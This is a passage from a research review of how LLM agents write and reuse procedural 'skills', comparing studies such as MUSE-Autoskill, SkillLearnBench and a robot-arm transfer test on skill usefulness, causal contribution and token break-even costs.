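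Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, let an agent solve a task and then write a skill from the successful attempt. They used 75 SkillsBench tasks and ran every agent on GPT-5.5. Their agent, MUSE-Autoskill, tests its skills and keeps notes on how each one performs. They gave its skills to a different agent, Hermes, whose average score rose from 37.24 to 51.90 per cent, compared with 48.02 per cent with human-written skills. Skills from Anthropic's Claude Code raised Hermes's score to 45.97 per cent, while those from OpenAI's Codex left it almost unchanged at 37.01 per cent.

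Hermes used each skill on the same task that had produced it. The result shows that one agent's written procedure can help another agent, but it does not show that the procedure helps on a new task. A skill made from a successful attempt may contain details specific to that solution, much as an option can lead to one fixed goal cell. In a task about adaptive cruise control, for instance, the skill included the file format that the automatic checker required.

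MUSE-Autoskill produced usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and its score on those tasks rose from 74.92 per cent without skills to 85.24 per cent with them. Subtracting these tasks from the reported overall average shows that it scored essentially zero on the other 28 without skills. Its skills therefore made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. Human-written skills, by the same arithmetic, raised its score on the other 28 tasks to about 24 per cent.

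### New versions of the same task

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a transfer test. Each of its 20 tasks has two to six versions with different data, numbers or wording. An agent writes skills from one version, and a fixed second agent then attempts every version, including the one used to write the skills. The table shows results for skills written by one of the six models tested. "Skills used" is the share of the supplied skills that the second agent invoked.

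| Source of the skills | Skills used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 58.0% | 30.3% |
| Revised after the agent reviewed its own attempt | 51.3% | 26.5% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| Written with Anthropic's Skill Creator procedure | 82.8% | 16.7% |
| Written by people | 87.7% | 74.5% |

All four automatic methods did better than using no skills. The best result closed only about 45 per cent of the gap between using no skills and using human-written ones, although Zhong and colleagues had chosen tasks that were hard without skills and solvable with the human-written ones. Extra rounds of revision helped when the feedback came from outside the agent, but when the agent relied on its own feedback, the skills tended to drift away from what the task required.

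The agent used 83 per cent of the skills from the Skill Creator procedure but solved few tasks. It used only half of the skills revised with a teacher but solved twice as many tasks. An agent's use of a skill is therefore a poor sign that the skill is useful.

### Skills from a different robot task

In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in which language models controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code. They gave each model one skill from a different task. For example, a model that had to put cheese and butter in a basket was given a skill for putting cans in one. The results were mixed, with 50 attempts per setting.

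| Model | Success on the first try, without and with the skill | Average time, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% → 44% | 86.0 → 66.3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% → 56% | 77.0 → 43.5 minutes |

The first change amounts to seven attempts and the second to two, so chance could explain either. The time savings are more consistent, but the averages include failed attempts, so they would also fall if an agent gave up sooner. Extra skills can also reduce success. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first try 52.5 per cent of the time when it had a skill from the right task and could add others from different tasks, compared with 67.5 per cent when it had only the right skill.

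Xie and colleagues also found that code could help a lot, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first try 67.5 per cent of the time with a same-task skill containing text and code, and 15.0 per cent of the time with the text alone. First-try success hardly changed for the other three models, but all four were faster with code. The two studies tested different things, however, because Feng and colleagues replaced the text with code, while Xie and colleagues added code to the text. A robot skill may also contain measuring and grasping procedures that are hard to reconstruct from a description.

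### Reuse, usefulness and contribution

Researchers often use "reuse" to mean that a skill was retrieved, that it was called, or that it helped solve a task, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Suppose a program retrieves a skill on 40 of 100 later tasks, and the model calls it on 12 of those 40. If the agent solves nine of the 12 with the skill and eight of the same 12 with the skill deleted, the skill contributed to about one extra success.

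- Reuse means that the agent retrieves, opens or calls a skill again.
- Usefulness means that the agent does better when it has the skills than when it doesn't.
- Causal contribution means that the content of a particular skill made the difference, and not the extra text in the prompt or another skill in the library.

| Study | How it measured reuse | How it measured usefulness | Evidence about the content of skills |
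|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Retrieval on later tasks | Later tasks, with and without skills | Swapped libraries and halves of libraries |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the agent opened a human-written skill | The same task, with and without skills | Inspection of selected records |
| Lin and colleagues | Skills passed to a second agent | The same task, with and without skills | Skills from three different agents |
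| Zhong and colleagues | Share of skills invoked | Versions of the same task, with and without skills | Comparison of writing methods |
| Xie and colleagues | Skills the agent selected | A different task, with and without a skill | Removal of the code |

Retrieval is the weakest of these measures of reuse. Feng and colleagues divided each sequence of tasks into 50 groups and counted the pairs of groups in which the program retrieved a skill from the earlier group during the later one. Subtask skills connected more pairs than whole-task skills on all three benchmarks, even after allowing for library size. But the program retrieves up to five skills whenever their descriptions are similar enough, whether or not the model uses them. Xie and colleagues likewise warn that their lists of selected skills do not show which parts an agent used or how much each skill contributed.

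The swapped libraries are the best evidence that the content of skills matters, because the agent, the tasks and the number of skills stayed almost the same. But the swaps changed hundreds of skills at once. To test a single skill, an experimenter would replace it with irrelevant text of the same length and rerun the tasks on which the agent had used it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study needs such controls. As with options, the experimenter should also remove similar skills together.

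### How many uses repay a skill

How often a skill is used also affects whether writing it saves tokens overall. The figures from Lin and colleagues allow a rough version of the break-even calculation in the previous section. MUSE-Autoskill typically used 364,000 tokens to write a skill, which then cut a run on the same task from 579,000 tokens to 499,000, so it broke even on the fifth use. Claude Code used 557,000 tokens to write a skill and saved 151,000 with each use, so it broke even on the fourth. Codex never broke even because it used nearly three times as many tokens with its own skills as without them, although its runs took less than half as long.

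These estimates are differences between medians and apply to repeated runs of one task, where a skill should save the most tokens. They also leave out any gain in accuracy, which may justify the extra tokens. But an agent that writes a skill after every task and uses most of its skills only once would spend more tokens than it saved.
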